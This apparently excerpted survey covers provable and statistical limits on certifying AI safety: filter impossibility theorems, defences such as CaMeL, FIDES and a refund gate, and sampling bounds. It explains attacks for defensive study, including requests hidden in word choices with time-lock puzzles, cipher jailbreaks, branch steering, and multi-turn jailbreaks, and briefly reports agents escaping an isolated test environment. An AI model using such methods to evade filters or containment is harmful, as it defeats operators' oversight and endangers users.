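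Even a very good search for failures cannot make up for the missing proof in every case. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, consider an AI that proposes attacks on a program and a checker that tries a limited number of them. One working attack proves the program unsafe. But if the checker reports that there is no attack whenever it reaches its limit, it will be wrong about infinitely many unsafe programs, however good the AI is. They point to the isolated test environment that OpenAI had tested and validated, and from which its agents escaped in July 2026. This theorem, too, concerns a single method applied to all programs, so it does not rule out a proof of safety for a particular program.

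### Finite computers and changing systems

Real products have time limits, which makes the question answerable. If a program may run for at most T steps, the gatekeeper can run it for T steps in an isolated copy of the system and see what happens. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can use far fewer steps in the worst case, because a program can run the checker on its own code and then do the opposite of what the checker predicted. He tried eight checkers with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The one that used the full limit was right about all eight programs written to defeat it, and each of the others was wrong about all eight.

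For programs with m bits of memory and no time limit, the worst-case number of steps grows in proportion to 2^m. At 300 bits, that is more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Such programs are rare unless somebody designs them. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6 percent were unsafe. Among the longest programs, an 8-step test missed 30 percent of the unsafe ones, but tests of 128 steps or more missed no unsafe programs of any length. A short test might therefore support a claim about ordinary use, but not about attacks, where someone could design such a program. Programs written by an assistant are not random sequences of instructions, however, so their failure rate in ordinary use could be different.

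*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about finite systems, using a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. An algorithm can check one fixed, finite system, although this may take impractically long. But no algorithm can confirm every statement that is true of all finite systems, because a statement can describe a computer's entire run as a finite grid, and confirming all such statements would require solving the halting problem. A universal verifier must therefore sometimes approve an unsafe system, fail to approve a safe one, or take too long. An issuer who certifies one named version can accept the risk of not approving a safe system, and withhold the certificate when the proof fails.

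The paper also covers systems that rewrite themselves. No algorithm can determine, for every such system, whether the next version will keep a safety property that the current one has. This is a good reason for a certificate to name an exact version. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behavior has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate, which seems too strong. If a separate program that the assistant cannot alter caps every refund, the cap holds for all later versions.

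### Filters that must judge every text

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) studies filters on a model's output. It calls a filter exact if it blocks every forbidden text and passes every permitted one. It proves that if the model can produce any finite text, an exact filter exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can determine whether the policy forbids any given text.

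If such an algorithm exists, the retailer can use it as the filter. To prove the converse, suppose someone has an exact filter. Then an algorithm can judge any text by searching for a prompt and a set of random choices that lead the model to produce it, and then applying the filter. If the policy is undecidable, every filter makes infinitely many mistakes, because the retailer could correct a finite number with a list of exceptions and so obtain an exact filter.

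A ban on certain phrases is decidable, but it is undecidable whether a statement of arithmetic is false or whether a program would do something harmful when run. The property in the refund certificate is decidable because the program that checks each refund always finishes with an answer. The theorem therefore does not rule out a perfect filter for this property, although the filter is only as accurate as the order records.

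Undecidable policies also have exact filters if the model's outputs have a maximum length, as they do in every real product, because a filter could then look up the correct verdict for each of the finitely many possible texts. The theorem therefore does not apply to deployed products, but this does not help much in practice, since nobody could compile so long a list.

A guarantee that allows some probability of failure is more useful. Amer and colleagues count mistakes regardless of how often they occur, but they also show that the average error can be made arbitrarily small. For any probability distribution of outputs, some finite list of texts covers, for example, 99.9 percent of what the model produces. A filter that passes only the permitted texts on that list never passes a forbidden one, and it blocks a permitted one at most once in a thousand outputs. The proof shows only that such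 a filter exists, and someone would still have to judge which texts on the list are permitted.

*BEAVER* (2025) describes software that calculates lower and upper limits on the probability that a particular model's answer to a particular prompt has a required property. The software explores a tree of possible answers, token by token, and updates the limits as it goes. If the acceptable answers found so far have a total probability of 0.97 and the unacceptable ones 0.01, for example, the true figure lies between 0.97 and 0.99. On three safety tasks and five models, *BEAVER* certified a larger number of risky prompts than a method based on sampling did, with less computation. Because the model and the prompt are fixed, the impossibility theorems do not rule out this kind of result, but the limits do not cover an email that an attacker has yet to write.

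A low average error does not protect against attackers either. Amer and colleagues give a simple lower limit on the expected loss each time someone uses the system:

expected loss ≥ α σ λ

Here α is the probability that the user is an attacker, σ is the probability that the attacker gets a forbidden output past the filter, and λ is the smallest loss that results. If one email in a thousand comes from an attacker who succeeds half the time and takes $100 with each success, the retailer loses at least 5 cents per email on average, or $25,000 on 500,000 emails. An issuer can still certify a bound on σ for a stated attacker, but the issuer has to support it with evidence about attacks.

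### Gödel's theorem and guardrails

Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of mathematical rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) extends this result to guardrails, the rules and filters that keep a model within a policy. He uses Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version, which concerns the length of the shortest program that prints a given text.

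Suppose a proof checker could confirm, for some text, that every program that prints it is more than a million bits long. A program could then search through all possible proofs until it found such a proof, and print the text. This program needs little more than the checker and the number one million, which takes 20 bits to write down. Unless the checker is enormous, the program is far shorter than a million bits, which contradicts the proof it found. The checker can therefore never confirm such a statement about any text, although the statement is true of almost all very long texts.

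Vassilev assumes an ideal system with unlimited computing power that accepts prompts of any length. A policy for this system blocks infinitely many prompts, because an attacker can always put another harmless sentence in front of a forbidden one. Some of these prompts therefore have no short program that prints them, but this is unprovable. Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy.

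That does not follow, because the unprovable statement is about the length of a program, and a filter does not need to know this length to decide whether a prompt is forbidden. A filter that blocks every email containing the word "bomb" enforces that rule perfectly, however complex the email. Vassilev defines the set of prompts in the proof as those that the policy blocks.

A second theorem extends the claim to real systems, which limit prompt length. One case of its proof relies on a false statement, so a checker's failure to prove that statement is not a defect. Because the limit makes the number of prompts finite, a large enough checker could also contain a table of the right answers.

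The Kolmogorov complexity of a text is the length of the shortest program that prints it. In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) proves that for any fixed proof system there is a threshold such that the system cannot prove that an interaction both complies with a policy and has a complexity above the threshold. The theorem does not show, as Hasan infers, that no fixed verifier can certify every complex interaction that complies, because the difficulty may lie entirely in proving the complexity. For example, a policy that approves every text beginning with "Dear" satisfies his assumptions, and a program can certify each approved text by reading its first four letters.

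Hasan accepts that individual outputs can come with their own proofs of compliance. Neither his theorem nor Vassilev's rules out a bounded certificate, or a universal one for simple policies. Vassilev's practical advice, to keep looking for new attacks and updating the rules, would be sensible even without the theorem.

### Messages that a weaker filter cannot recognize

Suppose a filter can read only plain English, while the model behind it can also decode a simple cipher. An attacker can get a forbidden request past the filter by enciphering it, and the model will decode it and obey. The retailer could block everything that looks enciphered, though this would also block a few legitimate emails. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that this defense can fail too, because an attacker can make the hidden request look like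 an ordinary message.

The method hides the request in the choice of words. If honest customers are equally likely to begin with "Hello" or "Good morning," an attacker can use the first for 0 and the second for 1, and write a code with many such choices. As long as the code looks like a series of coin tosses, the email looks like an honest one. But the filter could read the code as easily as the model could, so the code must also be unreadable to anyone without enough time to compute.

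For this, Ball and colleagues use a time-lock puzzle, which Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner introduced in 1996. The attacker multiplies two secret prime numbers to get n, picks a number r, and uses

r^(2^t) mod n

as the key to the hidden request, where "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. Without the primes, the only known way to find the key is to square r and take the remainder t times in a row, and extra computers do not help. With the primes there is a shortcut. Take n = 7 × 11 = 77, r = 2 and t = 10. Someone who does not know the factors squares ten times and gets 16. Someone who does can divide the exponent, 2^10 = 1,024, by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 and keep the remainder, 4. Since 2^4 is also 16, two squarings are enough. Real puzzles use numbers far too large to factor.

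The attacker can create the puzzle quickly. The model takes the time to solve it, then decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter that must decide much sooner cannot distinguish the email from an honest one.

The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles are secure, that honest messages vary enough to hide a code, and that the filter is much faster than the model. If the model needs about t steps, the theorem covers filters limited to fewer than about t^ε steps, for some ε between 0 and 1. Because the theorem does not specify ε, it does not establish whether a filter with a tenth of the model's computing power is too weak.

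The theorem differs most from a deployed product in the model it concerns. Ball and colleagues prove that for each kind of honest message there exists a model that no such filter can protect, and they construct one that searches for hidden puzzles and follows any instructions it finds in them. They acknowledge that this behavior is contrived. The constructed model behaves exactly like a normal one on almost all honest messages, so ordinary testing would be unlikely to expose it. They also prove versions of the theorem in which the model has a secret key, and these hold even against filters that have far more computing power.

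For the constructed model, the theorem rules out even a bounded certificate based on the filter, because an attacker needs only one email to get whatever the model would have done without the filter. A company that sells a small, fast filter therefore cannot certify that it will protect every model a customer might connect to it. The theorem still allows an issuer to certify the filter together with one particular model, given evidence that this model does not obey hidden requests.

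Models in use can already decode simple ciphers. In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) tested two small filters on 1,097 jailbreak prompts. Llama Guard let through 34 percent of them in plain text and 88 percent after a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet. ShieldGemma let through 79 percent and 92 percent. These figures do not measure how often a model would then comply, and the paper's only evidence on that is two examples with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers conclude that developers must spend at least as much on safety as on capability. That goes beyond their theorem, which concerns filters with much less computing power than the model and no access to its internals.

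Restricting the inputs leaves no room to hide a request. If customers had to choose one of eight refund reasons from a menu instead of writing an email, each choice could carry only three bits, far too few for a puzzle and an encrypted request.

Filtering the output instead of the input may also help. Ball and colleagues prove that some harmful outputs are indistinguishable from safe ones, even to a filter that runs longer than the model. But they construct the definition of harm along with the model, so that recognizing harm requires solving a puzzle. They accept that output filters are easy to build when harm is easy to recognize, as with a refund that the order records do not support.

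## Proofs about the software around the model

A program that compares refunds with order records is far easier to analyze than a language model. The retailer can therefore assume that an attacker dictates everything the model writes, and prove which actions the surrounding software will still block. The impossibility theorems do not rule out such a proof, because it concerns one short program.

### A gate in front of the payment system

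Suppose the refund assistant cannot pay anyone. It can only send an order number and an amount to a gate, a piece of ordinary code that controls the payment system. The gate first checks that the carrier's records show a lost parcel or the warehouse's records show a return. It then checks that

R + a ≤ P

where P is the price the customer paid, R is the total already refunded on the order, and a is the amount requested, which must be positive. If both checks succeed, the gate pays the card that the customer originally used. The assistant has no way to name another card.

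It is easy to prove that refunds on an order never exceed its price. The total refunded, R, starts at zero. Whenever the gate pays an amount a, it has just checked that the new total, R + a, is no more than the price P. The limit therefore holds after any number of requests, and the proof doesn't depend on the email, the model or the attacker. But the gate has to check the total and record the payment in a single step. Otherwise two requests for $80 on an $80 order could arrive together, and the gate would find R = 0 both times and pay both.

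The gate rules out refunds to a thief's card, refunds above the price, repeated full refunds, and refunds on orders with no record of a loss or return. This holds if the code is correct, the records are accurate, and the assistant has no other route to the payment system. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, calls a condition similar to the last one "complete mediation" and lists it among seven assumptions that a deployed system must meet for the paper's theorems to apply.

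Several failures remain possible. If a customer returns one of two shirts and the warehouse records only "returned," the assistant can refund both. If a customer sends back a box of stones and the warehouse logs it as a return, the gate will pay the refund. A hidden instruction can make the assistant refund another customer's lost parcel. The money goes to that customer's card, but they may have wanted a replacement. The assistant can also ignore a valid claim, or tell a customer that a refund is on its way when the gate has refused it.

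Even with the gate, the assistant could still request as many forbidden refunds as the example certificate allows, but the gate would stop all of them except those that the records wrongly appear to support. Under the stated assumptions, an issuer can certify that the total refund never exceeds its limit, with no sampling error. The issuer could multiply the failure rates of the assistant and the gate to estimate how often a forbidden refund gets past both, but only if the two failed independently.

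### Planning before reading

An assistant that can also search records and send emails could do harm without paying anyone, for example by emailing one customer's address to another. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, restricts the whole sequence of actions. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes its three parts. A privileged model reads the user's instruction and descriptions of the available tools, then writes a Python program for the task. A quarantined model reads emails and other untrusted material, but has no tools and can only return values. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks the owner's policies before every tool call.

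For a refund request, the privileged model might write these steps without seeing the email:

1. Ask the quarantined model for the order number in the email.
2. Look up the order.
3. If the records show a loss or a return, request a refund.
4. Otherwise, send a standard refusal.

If the email also contains an instruction to forward the customer list, only the quarantined model reads it, and the program has no step that forwards anything. The agent makes only tool calls that the plan allows, and the plan depends only on trusted information. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this guarantee control-flow integrity.

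An attacker can still corrupt the values that fill in the plan, such as the order number in step 1. If a program branches on the quarantined model's output, the attacker may also be able to choose the branch. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call this branch steering in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. They adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, and put fake cookie notices inside advertisements. The plan included a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's site.

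CaMeL's policies are meant to limit such damage, for example by forbidding the system from emailing private data to anyone who lacks permission to read it. But Foerster and colleagues point out that policies for clicks are hard to write, because the same click can log in, delete data or open a malicious site, depending on what is on the screen.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as stopping nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, while keeping comparable task performance. Later evaluations found larger drops in performance. Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among several cooperating agents and ran CaMeL on each, without any policies. Averaged over five models, the attack success rate fell from 12.9 to 0.2 percent. The share of harmless tasks completed fell from 87 to 73 percent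 for GPT-5.5 and from 78 to 38 percent for the older GPT-4.1. None of the attacks worked on GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so for that model the test measured only how much CaMeL reduced task completion.

Many of the lost tasks required the agent to see some data before choosing its next step. This is a greater problem when the agent works through a computer screen, where Foerster and colleagues' agent kept at most 57 percent of the performance of leading models. Policy checks can further reduce the number of tasks completed. Switching on CaMeL's checks halves that number for banking tasks, according to *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026).

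The few attacks that still succeeded in Peters-Gill and colleagues' test show that certifying components separately can leave the whole system vulnerable. In one, a coordinating agent copied text from a website into its instructions to a messaging agent. The messaging agent trusted those instructions because they came from its user, and sent a malicious link. The system violated control-flow integrity even though every agent satisfied it. To prevent this, the researchers send instructions and data between agents through separate channels. No attack then succeeded in 949 attempts per model, but GPT-5.5 completed only 66 percent of the harmless tasks and GPT-4.1 only 25 percent.

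### Labels that travel with the data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system built at Microsoft. FIDES also uses a quarantined model but lets the planner choose one action at a time. It attaches two labels to every piece of data. The integrity label says whether the data is trusted, and the confidentiality label lists who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece was. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one record, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a text that draws on both.

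Ordinary code can apply two rules before each tool call. The agent may take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if everything that led to it is trusted. The agent may send data only to people on that data's list of readers.

If the planner read emails directly, the first rule would stop the refund assistant from ever paying, because reading one email makes everything that follows untrusted. FIDES therefore stores the email in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to a tool without reading it, or ask the quarantined model a question about it and get an answer in a restricted format. A yes-or-no answer to "Does this customer want a refund?" carries one bit, which is too little to convey an instruction, so the retailer might let the planner act on it. An eight-digit order number also comes from the attacker's email, but it carries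 about 27 bits. The retailer would need to make an exception for it, and the gate's checks would be a reason to do so.

Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy, meaning that the agent does not copy protected data to places where unauthorized people can see it. The property does not cover what an observer can infer from the agent's choices. If the agent asks for a courier only when an order is worth more than $1,000, the courier learns something about the price, even though the message never mentions it. Costa and colleagues think blocking such inferences would rule out too many useful actions.

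In the FIDES researchers' AgentDojo tests with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its policy checks off, and none with the checks on. AgentDojo has no labels, so the researchers marked a kind of field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. The result therefore confirms that FIDES enforces its labels, but does not test whether a retailer would choose the right ones. The researchers also reviewed the successes AgentDojo had counted and excluded some, including attacks that changed only the text of an answer.

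The checks reduced the share of tasks completed. Averaged over the four kinds of task, the ordinary agent completed 84 percent without the checks and 42 percent with them. FIDES completed 50 percent with the same checks, so hiding the data in variables helped. A better model also helps. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES without checks came within 6.3 points of the ordinary agent. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that questions to the quarantined model add delay and use more tokens, but they did not try to reduce either.

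Some of the lost tasks were ones that FIDES is supposed to block. Several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is also what the agent does when a prompt injection succeeds.

### Getting the policy right

A proof about the surrounding software is only as good as its policy and the code that enforces it. Garby and colleagues found a gap in CaMeL's tracking. Suppose a program sets a flag "rich" to true, and changes it to false only if a customer's balance is small. CaMeL marks the flag as secret only when the program changes it. If the balance is large, the flag stays unchanged and unmarked, so CaMeL allows an email that depends on it and reveals that the customer is rich.

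Garby and colleagues built a small programming language, LLMbda, in which every value carries a label. They proved in the Lean proof checker that data cannot influence results it should not affect, except by stopping a run from finishing or through explicit exceptions. The theorem covers every program in the language, including programs that a model writes during a run, and the interpreter they verified is the one that calls the model. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, their agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks turned off, and 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. Those two attacks do not contradict the theorem, because it guarantees only that information flows as the labels require, and the owner must still decide which actions to forbid.

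A small change in policy can let an agent leak information. Dongol used another proof checker, Isabelle, to study 25 simple agents and asked whether hidden instructions let an attacker learn anything that the agent's normal work would not reveal. One theorem covers an agent that, as soon as it reads untrusted material, permanently loses every tool a hidden instruction could call. This agent leaks nothing extra, provided that each hidden instruction triggers a single call, the model obeys hidden instructions on a fixed schedule, and the attacker cannot observe timing. If the agent loses the tools even one step later, a hidden instruction can use them first.

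Human approval has a similar weakness. If an employee approves "one reply," a deceived model can use the approval to send a secret. Approving the exact reply prevents this. Dongol's theorems concern leaks rather than improper payments, but the same trick would work on an approval for "one refund," so a retailer that wants employees to approve large refunds should have them approve the order number and the amount.

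Dongol also notes that software is trivially secure if it refuses every request. A certificate for the gate should therefore include a separate measurement of how many valid refunds it pays.

### Replies without a specification

The gate can check an amount because "no more than the price" has an exact meaning. Nobody has defined as exactly what makes a reply accurate, relevant and not misleading. Costa and colleagues point out that an email could instruct the quarantined model to return an empty summary. FIDES would pass that summary on without breaking a rule that allows untrusted text in messages. Stricter rules quickly become useless. One of Dongol's agents, modeled on CaMeL, leaks nothing no matter how the quarantined model behaves, but only because its software blocks every reply that contains private data, including the honest ones.

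The retailer could instead limit the assistant to fixed sentences such as "We have refunded $40 to the card you used," with ordinary code filling in the amount after the gate has paid. The code could then guarantee that the sentence is true. But this works only for replies that the retailer has foreseen, and a customer with an unusual question would have to wait for an employee.

### Facts that are not in the command

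"Please refund order 4471" can be a proper request on Monday and an improper one on Tuesday if the retailer has issued the refund in between. Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026), in *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, studied this problem in natural-language interfaces to industrial controllers, the computers that run machines. In one example, an operator types "set machine speed to 100 RPM." The command is safe if the light curtain, a beam that detects people near the machine, is clear, but unsafe if something blocks it.

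A filter that reads only the command receives the same text in both cases. If it always gives the same answer, it is wrong in one of them. If it answers at random and allows the command with probability q, it is right with probability q in the safe case and 1 − q in the unsafe case. The expected number of correct answers is

q + (1 − q) = 1

out of two, however capable the model is.

Taukoor and colleagues tested four small open models on 15 such pairs, and counted a pair only if the model got both cases right. With the command alone, two models scored zero and two scored one, and both successes came from random variation between identical prompts. Adding the safety rules did not help. When they also supplied the machine's state, the scores were 13, 11, 4 and 0. This information made correct answers possible, but the models did not always use it. An ordinary program that applied the rules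 got all 15 pairs right, though this shows only that the information was sufficient, since the same rules had defined the correct answers.

Ordinary accuracy scores hid the problem. Given only the command, one model denied everything and was right in 33 of 50 cases, while another allowed everything and was right in 17. Their scores differed only because 33 of the cases were unsafe. Filters made to detect harmful text did no better at this task, because they also received only the command's text. Llama Guard 3 flagged none of the 28 commands whose safety depended on the machine's state. Granite Guardian 3 flagged 12 of them, but it also flagged 26 of 49 commands that the researchers had labeled harmless.

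The test was small, the researchers wrote most of the rules themselves, and no command reached a real or simulated machine. The argument about identical inputs does not depend on any of this. Taukoor and colleagues recommend that software translate the command into a proposed action, read the machine's state from a trusted source, check every applicable rule, and ensure that the state does not change between the check and the action. They would still keep the controller's own interlocks, which are conventional safety functions of the kind IEC 61508 covers. They gave the models complete, current readings and did not test faulty sensors or outdated readings.

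## Statistical tests on sampled inputs

Ordinary code can cap a refund, but it can't make the assistant read every email correctly or write an accurate reply. To certify those properties, the retailer has to run the assistant on a sample of emails and count the failures. The count gives an upper limit on the failure rate among all emails of the kind sampled. This works for a model of any size, because the retailer needs only the assistant's answers, and the number of tests doesn't depend on how many emails are possible.

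### Tests without a failure

Suppose the assistant fails on a share p of emails, averaged over the emails customers send and the random draws in its answers. It passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. To rule out a failure rate of p, the issuer needs so many tests that an assistant this bad would pass them all with a probability of at most α:

(1 − p)^n ≤ α

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

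n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − p)

For 95 percent confidence, α is 0.05. Since ln(0.05) is close to −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the required sample size is roughly 3/p. The last column of the table shows how long the retailer, which receives 500,000 emails a year, would take to receive enough real emails for 95 percent confidence.

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests at 95% confidence | Tests at 99% confidence | Time to receive the emails (95%) |
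|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 | half an hour |
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 5 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 2 days |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 | 3 weeks |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 460,515 | 7 months |
| 0.0001% | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 | 6 years |

A language model could answer three million emails much faster than customers could write them. The retailer could have another model write the emails, but the test result would then apply to that model's emails rather than to customers' emails.

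The 95 percent confidence level is a property of the test procedure. Among assistants that fail on exactly 1 email in 1,000, one in twenty would pass all 2,995 tests by luck. The probability that a particular assistant is good enough, given that it passed, also depends on how good assistants of its kind usually are.

An assistant has to fail much less often than the permitted rate to pass reliably. One that fails on 1 email in 2,000, half the permitted rate, passes all 2,995 tests only 22 percent of the time. Even one that fails on 1 in 10,000 passes only 74 percent of the time.

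### When some tests fail

An issuer can tolerate a few failures by running more tests. Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published the standard method in 1934. If x of n tests fail, the upper limit u is the failure rate at which x or fewer failures would have a probability of exactly α:

Σ_{k=0}^{x} C(n,k) u^k (1 − u)^(n−k) = α

Here C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n tests fail. When x = 0, the formula reduces to the zero-failure rule. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the two-sided version, which also gives a lower limit and allows an error probability of α/2 on each side.

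One failure in 2,995 tests raises the one-sided upper limit on the failure rate from 0.1 percent to about 0.16 percent. To certify a limit of 0.1 percent, the issuer needs about 4,740 tests if one fails and about 6,300 if two fail.

The issuer has to settle the test plan in advance. A tester who keeps adding emails until the limit falls below the target gives a bad assistant many chances to pass. A developer can do the same by submitting many versions. If a developer submits twenty assistants that each have a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 emails, the chance that at least one passes all 2,995 tests is 64 percent.

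### Certificates built on sampling

Chaudhary and colleagues designed the programming language Lumos so that a tester can state exactly which prompts a certificate covers. The tester describes the prompts as a graph whose nodes might be questions, people or road conditions, with edges connecting related nodes. A Lumos program repeatedly picks a random part of the graph, turns it into a prompt, sends it to the model and classifies the response. Because the draws are independent, the Clopper-Pearson formula applies to the count of safe responses. In driving scenarios, the image-reading model Qwen-VL had at most a 10 percent chance of responding safely to a right turn in the rain. Establishing that limit at 95 percent confidence would take only 29 tests if all 29 responses were unsafe.

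The Lumos researchers combined sampling with proof in their finding about Qwen-3 (4B) and private email information. They used BEAVER, which calculates bounds on the probability of a bad answer to one prompt, to account for the randomness of the answers, so they needed sampling only to account for the choice of prompts.

Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Risks in Multi-turn Conversation with Large Language Models*, certified whole conversations, in which an attacker approaches a forbidden subject gradually. They took 68 harmful goals, 28 of them chemical or biological and 40 about cybercrime. For each goal they had language models write related but less harmful questions, kept 100, and linked those with similar meanings. They then defined four ways to draw a conversation at random:

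- unrelated questions, some with jailbreak text in front
- a path of linked questions
- a path of linked questions that ends close to the goal
- a path that tends to move toward the goal after an answer and away from it after a refusal

They ran 50 conversations of each kind for each goal and had GPT-4o judge whether any answer revealed the forbidden information. The table gives the median 95 percent limits on the share of harmful conversations for two of the four kinds.

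| Model | Jailbreak text, chemical and biological | Jailbreak text, cybercrime | Reacting to refusals, cybercrime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.1–10.6% | 2.8–20.5% | 19.5–46.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.8–20.5% | 8.6–31.4% | 31.8–60.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.2–48.8% | 37.4–66.3% | 39.3–68.2% |
| Mistral Large | 55.4–82.1% | 65.2–89.2% | 56.5–83.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.4–82.1% | 72.1–93.5% | 54.3–81.3% |

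An attacker could choose and order five different questions from a set of 100 in about nine billion ways, but a sample of 50 conversations was enough to tell the models apart. It was too small to show that any model had a low failure rate. The best interval in the table, 0.1 to 10.6 percent, comes from one harmful conversation in 50. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would take 3,000 conversations, even if none were harmful. Wang and colleagues also computed 1,360 intervals, each at 95 percent confidence, so as many as 68 might miss the true rate.

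The choice of distribution changed the results considerably. Jailbreak text worked best on DeepSeek-R1, while the two safest models did worse on cybercrime when the questions were adapted to their refusals. Testing one question at a time would have missed much of the risk. For Claude Sonnet 4 on cybercrime, the lower limit on the failure rate for conversations exceeded the failure rate for single questions by more than five percentage points in 95 of 160 cases. The limits are valid for adapted questions because the researchers fixed the rule for adapting them in advance, but a real attacker can choose another rule.

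The filter in front of an assistant can also have a sampled certificate. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, used general-purpose models as filters by giving them written instructions. They searched for instructions that let through as many harmless messages as possible while keeping the share of missed attacks below a chosen limit. Trying many sets of instructions creates the same problem as submitting twenty assistants. One of their procedures therefore uses 20 sets written in advance and applies a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 10 percent chance of error by 20, so each set has to pass at 99.5 percent confidence.

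The correction makes certification hard when the sample is small. One of the data sets, Deepset, had 149 attacks available for certification. To certify a miss rate below 10 percent, a filter the tester chose in advance could miss at most nine of them, but a filter selected from 20 candidates could miss at most five. The procedure certified no filter on Deepset at the 10 percent limit with either model.

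The other procedure repeatedly rewrites the instructions in response to the results. It releases only coarse information about the certification data, which keeps the search from tailoring the instructions to them. In prompt-injection tests, it certified a filter for all 12 combinations of model, data set and limit, compared with eight for the simpler procedure. One test used BIPIA, a collection of instructions hidden in other text, with 903 attacks for certification. A filter built on GPT-5.4-mini with a 10 percent limit missed 1 percent of fresh attacks but let through only 78 percent of harmless texts. Raising the limit to 30 percent produced a filter that missed 18 percent of attacks and let through 89 percent of harmless texts. Jawad and colleagues also divided the BIPIA data at random 50 times, and every filter they certified stayed within its limit on fresh data.

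These guarantees are modest. Even the strictest allows one attack in ten through, and Jawad and colleagues exclude attackers who adapt or try repeatedly.

### What the formulas assume

The formulas treat the tests as independent trials with the same probability of failure. According to Zhao, this requires that the inputs come from the operational profile, the tests are independent, the judge is accurate, and the version stays fixed.

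A tester who picks difficult emails will find more faults but won't learn how often customers encounter them. Zhao illustrates this with a study by Edward Adams of nine large IBM software products. About a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in about 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 of these would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

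Even a random sample of last month's mail may not represent next month's. If a share w of future emails is of a kind absent from the tests, all of those might fail, and the upper limit rises from u to

(1 − w)u + w

If u is 0.1 percent and w is 2 percent, the limit is about 2.1 percent, which is 21 times u. Further tests on the old kind of mail barely reduce this limit.

Dependence between tests makes a sample less informative than its size suggests. Suppose the retailer runs the assistant ten times on each of 300 emails. That produces 3,000 results, but results for the same email tend to agree. A common approximation divides the number of results by

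1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of results per email and ρ is the correlation between them. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the 3,000 results are worth about 545 independent ones, and the limit after a perfect score is 0.55 percent instead of 0.1. A perfect score contains no information about ρ, so the retailer would have to assume a value. It is simpler to use 3,000 different emails. Zhao warns that tests can also share a customer, an incident, retrieved documents or the memory of an earlier conversation.

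A judge that overlooks failures makes the limit too low. If it catches a share s of them and raises no false alarms, the tester sees failures at a rate of sp, and the zero-failure rule limits sp instead of p. The limit on p is therefore

(1 − α^(1/n)) / s

A judge that misses a fifth of failures has s = 0.8, and dividing by 0.8 raises the upper limit on the failure rate by a quarter. If the judge finds no failures in 2,995 tests, the issuer can claim only a rate of at most 1.25 in 1,000. To claim at most 1 in 1,000, the issuer needs 3,744 tests in which the judge finds no failures.

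The issuer also has to measure s. If the judge catches 40 of 50 known failures, s might be as low as 68 percent at 95 percent confidence, which would raise the limit by almost half. The known failures should resemble the ones the judge will meet, and people have to identify them independently since, as Zhao points out, several judges can agree because they share a bias.

The last condition is that the version stays fixed. If the assistant fails its 2,000th test and the developer repairs it, the 1,999 earlier successes belong to a different version. A retailer that rents a model may not know when the provider changes it. Zhao cites research that found substantial differences between versions of ChatGPT only months apart.

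### Failure rates too low to test

Engineers met the limits of testing long before language models, in software for aircraft and nuclear plants. Aviation regulators expect a catastrophic failure of an airliner system less than once in a billion flight hours. A system that fails at a constant rate of λ per hour survives T hours with probability e^(−λT). To rule out λ, a tester therefore needs a failure-free period of

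T ≥ ln(1/α) / λ

| Failure rate to rule out, per hour | Failure-free hours at 95% confidence | Time with one copy running |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,996 | 4 months |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,573 | 34 years |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 342,000 years |

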